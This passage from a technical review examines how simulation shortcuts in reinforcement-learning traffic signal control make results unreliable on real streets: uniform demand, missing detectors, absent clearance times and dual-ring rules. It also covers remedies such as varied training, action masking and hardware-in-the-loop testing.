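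*Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (Zhu and Tan, 2026) uses "heterogeneity" to mean differences in congestion and sensor coverage between junctions, not differences between vehicles or drivers. Its learned policy blends two versions of max pressure, one that uses queues from detectors and one that uses travel times from connected vehicles, and max pressure still picks the phase. On a simulated network of 45 junctions in Qinzhou, China, the blend had 15.6% less delay than the queue version alone and 8.6% less than the travel-time version. The model measures queues in numbers of vehicles, so a truck counts the same as a car.

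Zhu and Tan's framework could still be useful for mixed traffic. They prove that queues stay bounded for any demand comfortably within the network's capacity, however the learned policy blends different versions of pressure, and the framework accepts other versions that meet its conditions. One based on occupied road length would be an obvious candidate. The policy could then give that version more weight where trucks are common, and a mistake in learning would increase delay without removing the guarantee. Nobody has yet shown that this works for trucks, and the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions about how vehicles discharge.

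### Buses and motorcycles

Buses differ from trucks in ways that mass and length do not capture. If the aim is to save people time, a bus with 40 passengers deserves more priority than an equally heavy truck with one driver, but the momentum reward distinguishes them only by mass. Buses also stop between junctions. Chen and colleagues note that a stopped bus can block the vehicles behind it, so the next junction may receive no vehicles from that lane for half a minute and then a whole group at once. Many cities let buses request an earlier or longer green, and fire engines or trains can override the signal plan altogether. Ordinary signals typically need several cycles to recover from such an override, and a policy trained only on private cars has had no training in doing so.

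Motorcycles violate a more basic assumption of the simulation, that vehicles queue in single file. The headway formula inherits this assumption from lane-based models. It gives a motorcycle about 2.2 metres long a headway of 1.35 seconds and counts it as 0.87 of a car. On streets where motorcycles dominate, riders filter between the cars, gather in front of them at the stop line and leave several abreast when the light changes. Riding two abreast halves the car equivalent to about 0.43, and larger groups lower it further. A simulator that lines motorcycles up would give such a road far too little capacity, the opposite of the error that trucks cause, and a policy trained in it would hold greens long after the motorcycles had gone.

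SUMO has an optional mode that divides lanes into narrower strips so that vehicles can ride side by side. In Mundane and colleagues' experiment, motorcycles make up 15% of the traffic and enter the reward as a small mass. The results are not separated by vehicle type, so they offer little guidance for a city where most of the queue is on two wheels. Most learned controllers use queue length per lane for both observation and reward, but that measure does not fit such a street very well. The occupied area in front of the stop line might work better, though it would require cameras and a simulator that moves riders sideways as well as forwards.

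## What does it miss when traffic arrives smoothly and at the expected rate?

Even with the right mix of vehicles, a simulator needs a rule for when each one enters the road. The usual rules simplify in four ways. Vehicles may enter at even intervals, such as one every five seconds. The hourly rate may stay constant, or the same hour may replay in every training episode. Researchers may test the controller on the demand it trained on. Simulated drivers may keep to their routes and departure times however long the signals delay them.

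A simulation can avoid one of these problems and still have the others. A recording of a real rush hour has uneven arrivals, but a policy that trains on it for 300 episodes and is then tested on the same recording has been exposed to only one rush hour.

Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which 62% of the papers used synthetic road networks and traffic flows, often simple ones. They saw a shift towards real data as early as 2022, so the share has probably fallen, but synthetic demand is still common. *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intelligent Traffic Control* (Pei, Borger and colleagues, 2025) trained its baseline controller on a fixed inflow of 400 vehicles an hour from each of 12 entry roads. Even the public Jinan and Hangzhou datasets contain only one hour of traffic each.

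### One lane, three kinds of arrival

A lane with 36 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle and a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour has a capacity of 18 vehicles per cycle, or 720 an hour. At a demand of 648 vehicles an hour, or 16.2 per cycle, it runs at 90% of capacity.

If the cars arrive uniformly, one comes every 5.6 seconds. The queue builds during red, clears during green and never carries over.

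Traffic engineers usually model random arrivals as a Poisson process, in which cars arrive independently of one another. The average is still 16.2 cars per cycle, but the standard deviation is about 4, and more than 18 cars arrive in roughly 27% of cycles. The extra cars wait through another red and delay the cars behind them. Unused green time from an earlier, quieter cycle cannot be saved to clear them.

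Platooned cars arrive in groups released by the previous signal. Suppose all 16 cars arrive in a tight group that takes 32 seconds to pass. At the same hourly flow, no car waits if the group reaches an empty stop line just as the light turns green, but every car waits 54 seconds if the group arrives just as the light turns red.

F. V. Webster, at Britain's Road Research Laboratory, published the classic formula for average delay at a fixed-time signal in 1958. Without a small correction at the end, it is

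d = C(1 − λ)² / (2(1 − λx)) + x² / (2q(1 − x))

Here C is the cycle length, λ the green share of the cycle (0.4), x the demand as a share of capacity (0.9) and q the arrivals per second (0.18). The left term is the delay if cars arrive perfectly evenly, and the right term is what randomness adds:

even arrivals: 90 × 0.6² / (2 × 0.64) = 25.3 seconds

randomness: 0.9² / (2 × 0.18 × 0.1) = 22.5 seconds

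Webster's correction subtracts about 6 seconds, leaving 42. A simulation with evenly spaced cars would therefore show about 25 seconds of delay on a lane where drivers wait about 42. The size of this error depends on how busy the lane is.

| Demand per hour | Share of capacity | Delay from even arrivals | Added by randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 50% | 20.3 s | 2.5 s |
| 540 | 75% | 23.1 s | 7.5 s |
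| 648 | 90% | 25.3 s | 22.5 s |
| 684 | 95% | 26.1 s | 47.5 s |

Going from 648 to 684 cars adds less than a second to the even part of the delay and 25 seconds to the random part. The formula assumes that conditions last long enough to settle, so it overstates the delay in a single hour when traffic is close to capacity. When cars are evenly spaced, running a lane at 95% of capacity adds almost no delay. A policy that trains on such traffic can give each road just enough green and get a good reward, but on a real street the same small margin of spare capacity produces long queues.

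If one vehicle in four is a truck with a passenger-car equivalent of 2, saturation flow falls by 20% and capacity drops from 720 to 576 vehicles an hour. Demand is still 648, so the queue grows by 72 vehicles an hour, and the formula no longer applies because x is above 1. The growing queue alone adds an average of 225 seconds to the wait of cars that arrive in the first hour. With demand at 360 cars an hour, the same cut would add only a few seconds. Errors about vehicles and demand therefore compound each other when roads are busy and have little effect otherwise.

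Platoons form in a network simulator without any special rule, because simulated signals release queues just as real ones do. But the entry rule still determines how vehicles arrive on the outer roads, and in a three-by-four grid, ten of the twelve junctions are on the edge.

### How a policy comes to depend on one pattern

If the 648 cars arrive evenly, the queue holds nearly ten cars after every 54-second red, so elapsed time predicts the queue exactly. A policy that ignored its queue readings and switched on a timer would lose no reward, so training would not teach it to use them. *A Robust and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as drifting towards an "open-loop" policy, which amounts to a memorised schedule such as switching after 15 seconds. That schedule may work very well on the training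 demand, so the training score may not reveal the problem.

Another cause is that balanced training traffic rarely produces queues as uneven as 25 cars on one road and two on the other, so the policy's estimates for that situation are unreliable.

### When the traffic changes direction

In *Quantifying the impact of non-stationarity in reinforcement learning-based traffic signal control*, Alegre et al. (2021) changed only how traffic was split between directions, keeping the total the same. They simulated a grid of 16 junctions in SUMO, with a separate table of Q-values for each signal. At first, one vehicle entered every 3 seconds on each of four north–south and four west–east routes. Then the rate fell to one every 6 seconds on each north–south route and rose to one every 2 seconds on each west–east route.

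When Alegre et al. stopped the learning when the traffic pattern changed, total waiting time rose quickly and kept oscillating. Too little green time on the busier roads explains a good part of this. Those roads now carried 1,800 vehicles an hour on two lanes, or 900 per lane. With two equal greens of 35 seconds in a 74-second cycle, only about 850 per lane can pass at a saturation flow of 1,800 per lane. An equal split suits the first pattern but leaves a growing queue under the second, and the fixed-time plan with that split also did worse after the change.

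Alegre et al. also tested agents that kept learning. Agents that observed both the queue and the density (how full the road was with moving and standing vehicles) recovered quickly from the first change, and their performance didn't drop at the later ones. Agents that observed only the queue had to relearn, because adapting to the new pattern had overwritten what they had learned about the old one. When queue readings were divided into four steps instead of ten, waiting time after one of the changes was up to three times as long. Alegre et al. conclude that poor sensors hurt performance more than changing traffic does. This conclusion applies to controllers that keep learning on the street and take 5% of their actions at random, which most deployment proposals don't include.

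*Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (Kwesiga, Guin and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test of frozen policies. It simulates a hypothetical junction in SUMO with the eight-phase structure of American field controllers, random arrivals and default, uncalibrated driver behaviour. Kwesiga and colleagues trained Model I on one demand pattern, A, and Model II on three, A, B and C. They used three further patterns, D, E and F, only for testing. They compared the learned policies with actuated control, which they re-optimised for each test pattern with the engineering program Synchro. On D, E and F, actuated control therefore had timings made for traffic that the learned policies had not encountered in training.

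On pattern A, both models cut average delay by 11% to 32%, depending on the movement. Kwesiga and colleagues measured how far the other patterns were from A with an index from image comparison that runs from 0 (identical) to 1. Pattern E was close to A, at 0.22, and both models beat actuated control on most movements. Pattern D was the furthest, at 0.60. There, Model I had longer delays than actuated control on the eastbound left turn and the eastbound through movement, while Model II still had shorter delays on most movements, including the busiest. Model II had slightly longer delays on two left turns with 60 vehicles an hour each, probably because a reward that adds up everyone's delay gives little weight to movements with few vehicles.

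Varied training improved robustness considerably, but the three test patterns are not fully independent tests. D and F differ by only 0.10, and D differs by 0.35 from pattern B, which Model II had trained on. Kwesiga and colleagues also kept every pattern between 50% and 105% of capacity. Below that range, minimum green times determine the signal timing, and above it, both kinds of control behave like a fixed plan. Staying within the range makes differences easier to detect, but it excludes late-night traffic and severe surges.

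### When the volume changes

Small, uniform changes in demand seem to disrupt a policy less. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) describes a policy tested without retraining on 15% less and 15% more traffic than in training. With 15% less traffic, average delay was 26.3 seconds, against 35.8 under actuated control and 43.3 under a fixed-time plan. With 15% more, the delays were 29.4, 46.8 and 52.1 seconds. The policy's reduction in delay relative to actuated control was 26% in the lighter traffic and 37% in the heavier traffic.

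Huang and colleagues tested a much bigger drop in traffic. They modeled Zhongzheng East Road in Taoyuan, Taiwan, in VISSIM, with five closely spaced signals and only four-wheeled vehicles. They trained the agents on a peak hour of about 4,800 vehicles and then also tested them on an evening hour of about 1,800. Half of the policies trained with fixed turning shares. For the others, they multiplied each turning share by a random factor at the start of every episode and rescaled the shares to add up to one. If 70% of drivers go straight, 20% left and 10% right, and the factors are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0, the new shares are about 62%, 27% and 11%.

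| Controller | Travel time, peak | Travel time, off-peak |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan | 383.9 s | 129.2 s |
| Max pressure | 265.8 s | 126.6 s |
| RL observing neighbours, fixed shares | 249.5 s | 130.3 s |
| RL observing neighbours, varied shares | 230.6 s | 124.4 s |
| RL observing the whole road, fixed shares | 262.2 s | 135.7 s |
| RL observing the whole road, varied shares | 256.4 s | 119.3 s |

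All the policies trained on fixed shares easily beat the fixed-time plan at the peak but were slightly slower than it off-peak. Training on varied shares corrected this, although the off-peak gaps are small. The neighbour-observing policy was 5 seconds faster than the fixed-time plan and 2 seconds faster than max pressure, and the table gives no measure of spread. The reported reduction in waiting time of "over 10%" was also not uniform. For the same policy, varied shares cut off-peak waiting from 50 to 44 seconds but raised peak waiting from 215 to 231.

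Huang and colleagues varied the turning shares in training, yet the remedy carried over when they tested a change in volume. This fits their explanation that the variation forces a policy to use its readings. They did not vary the volume in training because waiting time rises with traffic whatever the controller does, so the reward would have varied between episodes for reasons unrelated to the quality of the policy.

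### Surges and incidents

Rodrigues and Azevedo (2019), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, simulated one four-way junction in the commercial simulator AIMSUN, using traffic demand measured by detectors at a real junction between 7 and 11 a.m. They added incidents and surges in traffic. In one scenario, traffic from the north rises to 2.5 times its normal level for two hours, as it might after a concert.

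A policy trained on ordinary mornings did far worse in that scenario than one trained on it, and its results were erratic. When an incident blocked the left lanes of one approach, total travel time nearly tripled in the worst cases. The table shows the average travel time in each scenario for policies that trained on it.

| Scenario | Actuated control | RL trained on the scenario | Lead of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
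| Ordinary morning | 300 s | 202 s | 33% |
| 30% less traffic | 171 s | 168 s | 2% |
| Crowd heading to an event | 304 s | 238 s | 22% |
| Crowd leaving an event | 319 s | 306 s | 4% |
| One approach closed | 227 s | 197 s | 13% |
| Lanes blocked | 324 s | 258 s | 20% |

Even with the right training, the learned controller's lead over the actuated one ranges from 2% to 33% depending on demand, so a paper that tests a single demand level could report almost any figure in that range. The actuated controller here used AIMSUN's default settings, which probably inflate the lead throughout.

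Rodrigues and Azevedo found that a policy trained for 40 episodes on ordinary mornings adapted to the departing concert crowd within a couple more episodes, which took less training than starting from scratch. But each episode lasts four hours, including two hours of surge. A real crowd would have gone home before the adaptation finished, so the policy has to adapt in simulation beforehand, for events that someone has anticipated.

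The largest failure in recent work came from a road closure. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (Nguyen, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) compared five RL controllers with the paper's own predictive controller on a simulated grid of 16 junctions. One of the five, IDQN, gives each signal its own deep Q-network. With mild incidents, its average travel time was between 149 and 220 seconds, against roughly 290 for a fixed-time plan. When a closure outlasted the simulated hour, IDQN's average travel time was 573 seconds, compared with 349 for the fixed-time plan.

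### Cars that never get in

When a queue fills an entry road, the next vehicle waits outside the simulated network. Whether that wait counts depends on the metric. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) defines average travel time over completed trips only. *PDLight* (2020) includes unfinished trips but measures each one from when the vehicle enters the network.

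Suppose 1,000 cars try to enter a road network. Controller A lets them all in, and their travel time averages 300 seconds. Controller B lets in 900, which average 280 seconds, and keeps the other 100 waiting outside for an average of 1,200 seconds. B's average is 20 seconds lower than A's if only the cars that entered are counted, but 72 seconds higher, at 372, if all 1,000 are.

Nguyen and colleagues separate the two scores and count every scheduled vehicle from its intended departure. On a model of 21 junctions in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 4,240 scheduled vehicles per run, max pressure left an average of 193 vehicles outside the network, against 27 under the fixed-time plan. With every scheduled vehicle counted, max pressure still had the shorter average travel time, 310 seconds against 333, but it completed 55 fewer trips. MPLight, an RL controller also based on pressure, left 162 vehicles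 outside, and its average travel time of 340 seconds was slightly longer than the fixed-time plan's.

This was partly because many lanes at the stop line were short (median 24 metres), so max pressure did not count the queue behind them. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it a count of the vehicles stopped further back, the number left outside fell from 193 to 15 and average travel time fell by 41 seconds. On their artificial grid, every vehicle got in and the two metrics differed by at most 0.2 seconds. The choice of metric matters when roads are full, which is also when a controller's ranking matters most.

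### Drivers who respond to the signals

In Pei and colleagues' simulation, drivers take the path with the fewest road segments, no matter how long the queues are. Real drivers try other streets to avoid queues, and some leave home earlier or later.

In the Webster example, increasing the lane's green from 36 seconds to 42 cuts the formula's delay from 48 seconds to 27, again before the correction. Some drivers on a parallel street then switch to the improved road, and once about 125 an hour have done so, its delay is back at 48 seconds. The change still helps drivers on the parallel street, which is now emptier, but the improved road does not keep the 21-second reduction that a simulation with fixed routes would report.

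Fixed routes can also exaggerate how bad the rival controller is. If a poorly timed signal causes a jam, simulated drivers keep joining it, while some real drivers would go around. On a real street, both effects would tend to shrink the measured difference between a good and a bad controller.

A learned policy may also cause a demand shift it never trained for, because making one road faster draws drivers to it and changes the volumes and turning shares at the policy's own junction. This would take days or weeks as drivers form new habits, far longer than a one-hour episode. To capture it, a study has to alternate between running the signals and letting drivers choose routes again until neither the signal timings nor the routes change much, which multiplies the computation needed for training.

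### Training on many patterns

Training on varied demand has the best evidence of the proposed remedies, mainly from Kwesiga and colleagues. Their training took about 1,250 episodes to level off instead of 500, and the only measurable loss in performance on the original pattern was slightly longer delays on two left turns.

Pei and colleagues automate part of the choice of training patterns. They start from eight demand scenarios, one from vehicle recordings in central Athens and seven synthetic. Every ten simulated minutes, a second learning agent picks weights for mixing the eight. Its reward is the total waiting time, so it learns which mixtures the signal controller handles worst. The second agent then stops learning, and the controller trains further on the mixtures it generates. Compared with the baseline trained only on even inflows, the retrained controller had up to 51% shorter queues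 and 38% higher speeds in the worst cases. Because the baseline was trained on only one pattern, these gains reflect both the search for hard cases and the greater variety of training patterns.

The method also cannot produce more traffic on a road than the heaviest of its eight scenarios does, because the weights are never negative and add up to one, which makes the inflow a weighted average. If the heaviest scenario sends 900 vehicles an hour down a street, the controller never trains on more than 900 there. The second agent learned the weaknesses of the original controller, so it does not look for new ones that appear during retraining.

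Training under more varied conditions doesn't always make a controller more robust either. Nguyen and colleagues trained each of their five RL controllers with and without random incidents and kept the version that did better in the tests. The version trained without incidents did better for four of the five controllers on the grid, while the version trained with incidents did better for four of the five in Ingolstadt. They trained only one model per condition, so some of this may be chance.

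### Observations that do not depend on volume

A designer can instead give the controller each road's share of the waiting vehicles rather than the count. Queues of ten and five cars then give the same input as queues of twenty and ten, so what the controller learns in a quiet hour carries over to a busy one. Dividing each queue by the road's capacity, as Alegre et al. do, keeps the values between 0 and 1 on any road, but they still rise with traffic.

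The trouble with removing volume altogether is that the best timing depends on it. Turning shares mostly determine how to divide the green, but volume determines how long the cycle should be, because every phase change costs lost time. Webster also gave a formula for the cycle length with the least delay:

C = (1.5L + 5) / (1 − Y)

L is the lost time per cycle, and Y is the sum over the phases of the busiest lane's flow divided by its saturation flow. With 10 seconds of lost time, the best cycle is 40 seconds when Y is 0.5 and 100 seconds when Y is 0.8. A controller that receives only shares gets the same input in both cases, so it cannot set the right cycle for each. Adding density, which Alegre et al. found very useful, restores this information, but they note that sensors that can measure it along a whole road are expensive.

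### Detecting a shift and falling back

A system can detect traffic that differs from its training and change how it controls the signals, instead of relying on one policy for everything. Engineers already do a simple version of this with separate timing plans for different hours and days. Alegre et al. describe two similar learning methods, RL-CD from 2006 and Context QL from 2019. Both detect when traffic stops behaving as before, keep separate knowledge for each pattern, and respond to changes with more learning. A more cautious system would use the same kind of detector to hand the junction over to actuated control.

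Random arrivals limit how fast any such detector can work. At 648 vehicles an hour, a five-minute count averages 54 with a standard deviation of about 7. If demand doubles after a concert, the next count rises by about 54, which is easy to detect. If demand rises by 15%, the count rises by only about 8, which often happens by chance, and it takes roughly half an hour of counting to distinguish the rise clearly. On the lane in the Webster example, a 15% rise takes demand from 90% to just over 100% of capacity, so the queue grows during that half hour. A more sensitive alarm would go off sooner but give more false alarms, and each switch between plans itself disturbs traffic.

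The fallback also has to handle unusual traffic well, which rules out some obvious candidates. When the crowd left the event in Rodrigues and Azevedo's simulation, average travel time was 319 seconds under actuated control and 414 seconds under the fixed-time plan.

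## What can a simulated controller see and do that a street controller cannot?

A controller needs a reliable count of vehicles to notice that demand has shifted. A simulator provides one at every step, along with each vehicle's position and speed, as far back along the road as the researcher likes. A street controller has only what its detectors register. In the survey that Chen and colleagues cite, 67% of papers on RL signal control did not specify a source for the data their controllers would observe.

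### What detectors miss

The most common detector is the loop, a coil of wire in the road surface that registers metal above it. Loops are fairly cheap and accurate in any weather, but they wear out. Cameras and radar sit above the road and can cover several lanes. Both lose accuracy in bad weather, and cameras also do poorly at night and on fast roads.

All of these sensors have a short range. Al Rafi and colleagues take typical ranges from detector handbooks, about 60 metres for cameras and between a few metres and 35 metres for loops. Only special layouts for high-speed roads approach 100 metres. If each queueing car takes up 7.5 metres, a camera with a 60-metre range can see eight of them. When 25 cars are waiting north–south and nine east–west, the cameras therefore count eight on each road. This is another case of state aliasing, caused by the sensor's range instead of the mix of vehicles.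 A controller that stores earlier readings can partly resolve it, because after 15 seconds of green the camera's zone is nearly empty if nine cars were waiting but still full if there were 25.

Detectors also fail outright. Al Rafi and colleagues cite a seven-month study of 2,263 freeway loops, in which 25% reported no data and the others were missing 29% of their measurements on average, so only about 53% of the expected data arrived. Loops at junctions may be more or less reliable, but a junction needs many of them. If each of eight detectors had an independent 25% chance of having failed, all eight would work at only about one junction in ten.

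A dead detector often reports zero, the same reading as an empty lane. Ordinary controllers commonly handle a known fault by serving that lane every cycle, as if a car were always waiting. A learned policy has no such default unless somebody adds it, so it may withhold green from a lane full of cars.

Smaller errors can also add up. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of the SURTRAC adaptive system corrected underestimated queues by comparing counts from an upstream detector with counts at the stop line. But if the upstream detector misses 3% of vehicles and the stop-line detector misses 1%, then at 648 vehicles an hour the estimated queue will be about 13 cars too low after an hour, whereas a simulator's count does not drift.

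### Training with lanes missing

In *HALight*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained controllers on incomplete data, using CityFlow models of two districts of Hangzhou, Xiasha with nine junctions and Gudang with 16. Each incoming lane had a set chance, from 0% to 40%, of reading zero for an entire one-hour episode. The table gives average travel time in seconds on Gudang in heavy traffic.

| Controller | All lanes reporting | 10% missing | 20% missing | 40% missing |
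|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time plan | 333 | 333 | 333 | 333 |
| Shared policy, Q-learning | 304 | 317 | 360 | did not converge |
| Shared policy, pressure-based | 306 | 333 | 363 | did not converge |
| Shared policy, graph network | 304 | 352 | 365 | did not converge |
| Separate policies, updated in sequence | 305 | 363 | 367 | 392 |
| Separate policies, updated independently | 305 | 313 | 314 | 317 |
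| HALight | 304 | 310 | 313 | 314 |

With data from every lane, the six learned controllers are within two seconds of one another, so a test with perfect sensors would not help anyone choose between them. With data missing from 20% of lanes, four of the six are slower than a fixed-time plan that uses no detectors. These policies were trained with missing lanes, so the results don't show how a policy trained on complete data would perform when a detector fails.

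All six learned controllers remember past readings. In HALight, each junction also sends its neighbours an eight-number message at every step, so a junction with a dead lane can still get some indication of approaching traffic. HALight's training method, which updates the junctions' policies in sequence, depends heavily on these messages and did no better than 392 seconds without them. But the simpler method, with independent updates and no messages, stayed within about three seconds of HALight throughout.

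The results on Xiasha are less encouraging. In heavy traffic there, HALight's lead over the fixed-time plan shrank from 23 seconds with data from all lanes to 4 seconds with 40% missing, and the spread of its results was 28 seconds.

The reward used in this training is available only in a simulator, because it counted the queue in every lane, including lanes whose readings were zero. The policy was therefore penalized for neglecting cars it could not observe. A policy that kept learning on a street would get its reward from the same broken detectors, so it would receive no penalty for leaving a lane with a broken detector on red.

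### What has to happen between two greens

Hu and colleagues' simulator has no yellow light between phases, so a policy can change phase every 10 seconds without losing any green time.

Engineers calculate the necessary interval, the intergreen time, for every pair of conflicting movements. Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, list its three components, which combine as

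intergreen = crossing time + clearance time − entering time

The crossing time is how long after the end of green a vehicle may still pass the stop line. The clearance time is how long the last such vehicle needs to get its rear past the point where the two movements meet, and it depends on who is crossing. The entering time is how long the first vehicle of the next movement needs to reach that point. Suppose the meeting point is 20 metres beyond the stop line, and pedestrians cross a road 12 metres wide.

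| Road user | Distance to cover | Speed | Clearance time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 5 m long | 25 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 s |
| Semi-trailer, 16.5 m long | 36.5 m | 10 m/s | 3.7 s |
| Semi-trailer, turning | 36.5 m | 5 m/s | 7.3 s |
| Cyclist, 2 m long | 22 m | 4 m/s | 5.5 s |
| Pedestrian | 12 m | 1.2 m/s | 10.0 s |

A signal with clearance times set for cars would give the next road a green light while a trailer was still in the intersection. Longer clearance times are unnecessary in a simulator with only cars, and a simulator that doesn't model clearance requires none.

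Pedestrians also lengthen the green. Two cars waiting on a side street need about 6 seconds, but if someone also wants to walk across the 20-metre main road, the side street's green has to last 24 seconds, with 7 for stepping off the kerb and 17 for walking across. A policy trained without pedestrians would learn to return to the main road about 18 seconds earlier. Pedestrians are also hard to count, because a push button records that somebody is waiting but not how many people. Some cities give pedestrians a few seconds' head start over turning cars, but in 2022 Chen and colleagues knew of no RL work that let the controller set this head start.

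The rules for yellow and all-red times also vary by place. Chen and colleagues note that the US federal manual leaves these times to "engineering judgement", and that states add their own recommendations. A policy trained with one set of times may therefore be slightly wrong for another city.

Some signals also show drivers a countdown, so the controller has to commit to a change before it happens. If the countdown lasts 20 seconds and the policy decides every 10 seconds, each decision takes effect two decisions later. At a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, a lane on green can discharge ten cars in those 20 seconds, so the queue that prompted the decision may be gone. Al Rafi and colleagues tested delays of up to 60 seconds and found them the most damaging mismatch in their benchmark.

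### The dual-ring rules of American signals

In the United States, the order of phases is also restricted. Engineers there number the left-turn and straight movements at a four-way junction from 1 to 8 and call each one a phase, so what this report has called a phase is a pair of theirs. The numbers form two sequences called rings, 1 to 4 and 5 to 8, and the controller serves one movement from each ring at a time. A barrier separates the movements of one road (1, 2, 5 and 6) from those of the other (3, 4, 7 and 8), and both rings must cross it together. These rules allow only eight of the 28 possible pairs of movements.

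The rules also limit the order of phases. Suppose north–south left turns go first, and 12 more left-turning cars arrive after the signal has switched to north–south straight. In most RL simulators, a policy can return to the left-turn phase within seconds. Under the dual-ring program, the signal has to serve the east–west road first, so those drivers wait for most of a cycle.

Al Rafi and colleagues took real programs of this kind from Tempe and Bullhead City, Arizona. The versions with barriers rule out about 43% of phase changes, and the strictest version allows only one next phase after each phase. If the policy selects a change that the program forbids, the signal discards it and holds the current phase.

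### LemgoRL

The LemgoRL simulator, built by Müller, Rangras and colleagues, includes many of these constraints in its training environment from the start. It models a single congested junction, OWL322, in the German town of Lemgo. Each of the four approaches has a pedestrian crossing, a left-turn lane and a shared lane for going straight and turning right. Cyclists ride among the cars on the east–west road. On the north–south road they have their own lane and a waiting area in front of the cars.

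The researchers counted traffic there one afternoon from 15:00 to 16:10, in five-minute periods and by direction, with separate counts for cars, motorcycles, trucks, trucks with trailers, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. From the counts they calculated the chance that each type of road user appears in any given second, so no two training episodes are quite the same. Buses follow the local timetable and stop at the real stops.

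The policy chooses among seven phases that traffic engineers designed and that the real junction uses. An eighth, all-red, appears only during transitions. The policy makes a decision every second, the usual processing interval of German signals, but a separate program, the traffic signal logic unit, determines what the lights show. Traffic engineers wrote it in LISA, commercial software for planning real signals. A decision passes through these steps:

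1. The policy requests a phase.
2. The logic unit checks the request against the minimum greens and permitted transitions.
3. If the change is legal, the unit starts it, with the proper intergreen times. Otherwise it ignores the request and keeps the current phase.
4. SUMO displays the resulting signal colours and moves the traffic forward by one second.

For example, phase 2 lets east–west vehicles go while pedestrians cross the northern and southern arms, and phase 3 lets only the vehicles go. A request to switch from phase 2 to phase 3 has no effect until phase 2 has lasted 10 seconds. The policy observes its pending request and how long that request has been pending, so it has some information about refusals.

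LemgoRL also limits what the policy observes. Its virtual detectors reach 45 metres from the stop line on three approaches, enough for about six queueing cars, and 30 metres on the fourth, enough for about four. Within that range the readings are still exact. The sensors at the real junction couldn't supply this much information, and Müller and colleagues say that collecting it would need additional cameras or radar.

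Over 20 test episodes, vehicles waited an average of 38 seconds under the learned controller, 63 under a simple rule that always served the longest queue, and 96 under a fixed sequence with the junction's current rush-hour durations. The average pedestrian wait was 2 seconds under the learned controller, but that figure probably includes the time when nobody was waiting, since the signal rules alone would make many pedestrians wait longer. The fixed sequence had the highest average vehicle speed, 8.5 metres per second against 7.8.

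### Refused requests and action masking

A logic unit keeps the junction safe, but it makes learning harder when it refuses the policy's requests. During the first 10 seconds of phase 2, phase 2 continues whatever the policy requests, but the algorithm credits the next reward to the requested phase. Several different actions then appear equally good or bad for reasons unrelated to traffic, and much of the trial and error produces no information.

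A policy can also get stuck after training ends. If it selects a forbidden change and the signal holds, the traffic is almost the same one second later, so the policy selects the same change again. This can continue until the traffic changes or the phase reaches its maximum length.

Action masking removes illegal requests before the policy chooses. At each step, a table of rules marks every phase as allowed (m = 1) or not (m = 0), and the probabilities become

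new probability of a = m(a) · p(a) / sum of m(b) · p(b) over all phases b

If a policy gives three phases probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the first is illegal, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4, so the algorithm learns only from actions that are carried out.

Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, compared refusals with masking in LemgoRL, training five policies with each. With refusals, two of the five got stuck at a training reward of about −3,000, while the other three reached about −1,800. With masking, all five reached about −1,800, most of them in roughly half the training steps.

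Müller and Sabatelli average the best three policies of each group, which leaves out the two that got stuck. By that measure, masking shortened the average queue from 55 to 51 metres. Across all five policies, the average queue was 63 metres with refusals and 52 with masking. The larger difference is the better guide for a city that can do only one training run.

Pedestrians waited longer under masking. Among the best three policies, the longest pedestrian wait averaged 18.7 seconds with masking and 14.1 with refusals. The reward weighted a pedestrian's waiting time at a quarter of a vehicle's, and the policies with masking optimised that reward better. Masking enforces the minimum crossing time, but how long pedestrians wait to cross still depends on the reward.

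Masks can also rule out behaviour that is legal but unpleasant. Some policies turned the east–west road red, started the all-red period, which lasts more than 6 seconds, and then gave the same road green again because new cars had arrived. A mask that forbade this reduced the reward of the best three policies from −707 to −750, about the same as the best three with refusals. The mask also brought the longest pedestrian wait back down to 14.8 seconds.

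A simpler variant leaves training unchanged and applies the mask only on the street. When the policy requests a forbidden change, the mask substitutes the policy's highest-ranked legal option. The signal then always responds, but the policy still learned its estimates in a simulator that allowed every change.

### A real controller and simulated traffic

Even a careful software copy of the rules may behave differently from the equipment in the roadside cabinet. Hardware-in-the-loop simulation tests the equipment itself by connecting a real signal controller to simulated traffic. The controller sets the lights, the simulator moves the vehicles, and the algorithm responds to the resulting traffic.

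*Enabling Real-Time Phase Control in Traffic Signal Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Zhang, Zachár and colleagues, 2026) connects an Econolite Cobalt, a commercial controller built in 2021, to a four-way junction simulated in SUMO. Such controllers normally run stored timing plans. The researchers replaced these with a program they wrote to translate an algorithm's decisions into standard commands for the controller. The program rejects pairs of conflicting movements, sends the command, and then checks ten times a second whether the lights have changed.

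The program drops any new command while the lights are changing, which took 5.18 to 5.20 seconds per change with 3 seconds of yellow and 2 of all-red. This caused no trouble in these tests, where the algorithm usually decided every 10 seconds, but a policy that decided every second, as in LemgoRL, would lose about five decisions at each change. If the lights have not changed as expected within 10 seconds, the program stops sending commands until another process triggers a recovery. A controller on a street would need a fallback plan for that period.

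The program added less than a millisecond on average between a decision and the outgoing command, not counting the controller's response, the clearance period or the check afterwards. The 5-second clearance is a much longer delay. The tests covered timing and commands, not how well any learned policy handles traffic. They also included no pedestrians and used a minimum green of only 3 seconds, well short of the 10 seconds that the Lemgo crossing requires.

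Zhang and colleagues describe their system as the first of its kind for choosing phases in real time, but the Minnesota transport department's *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) had already described a similar test, in which max pressure ran simulated traffic through a commercial MaxTime controller.

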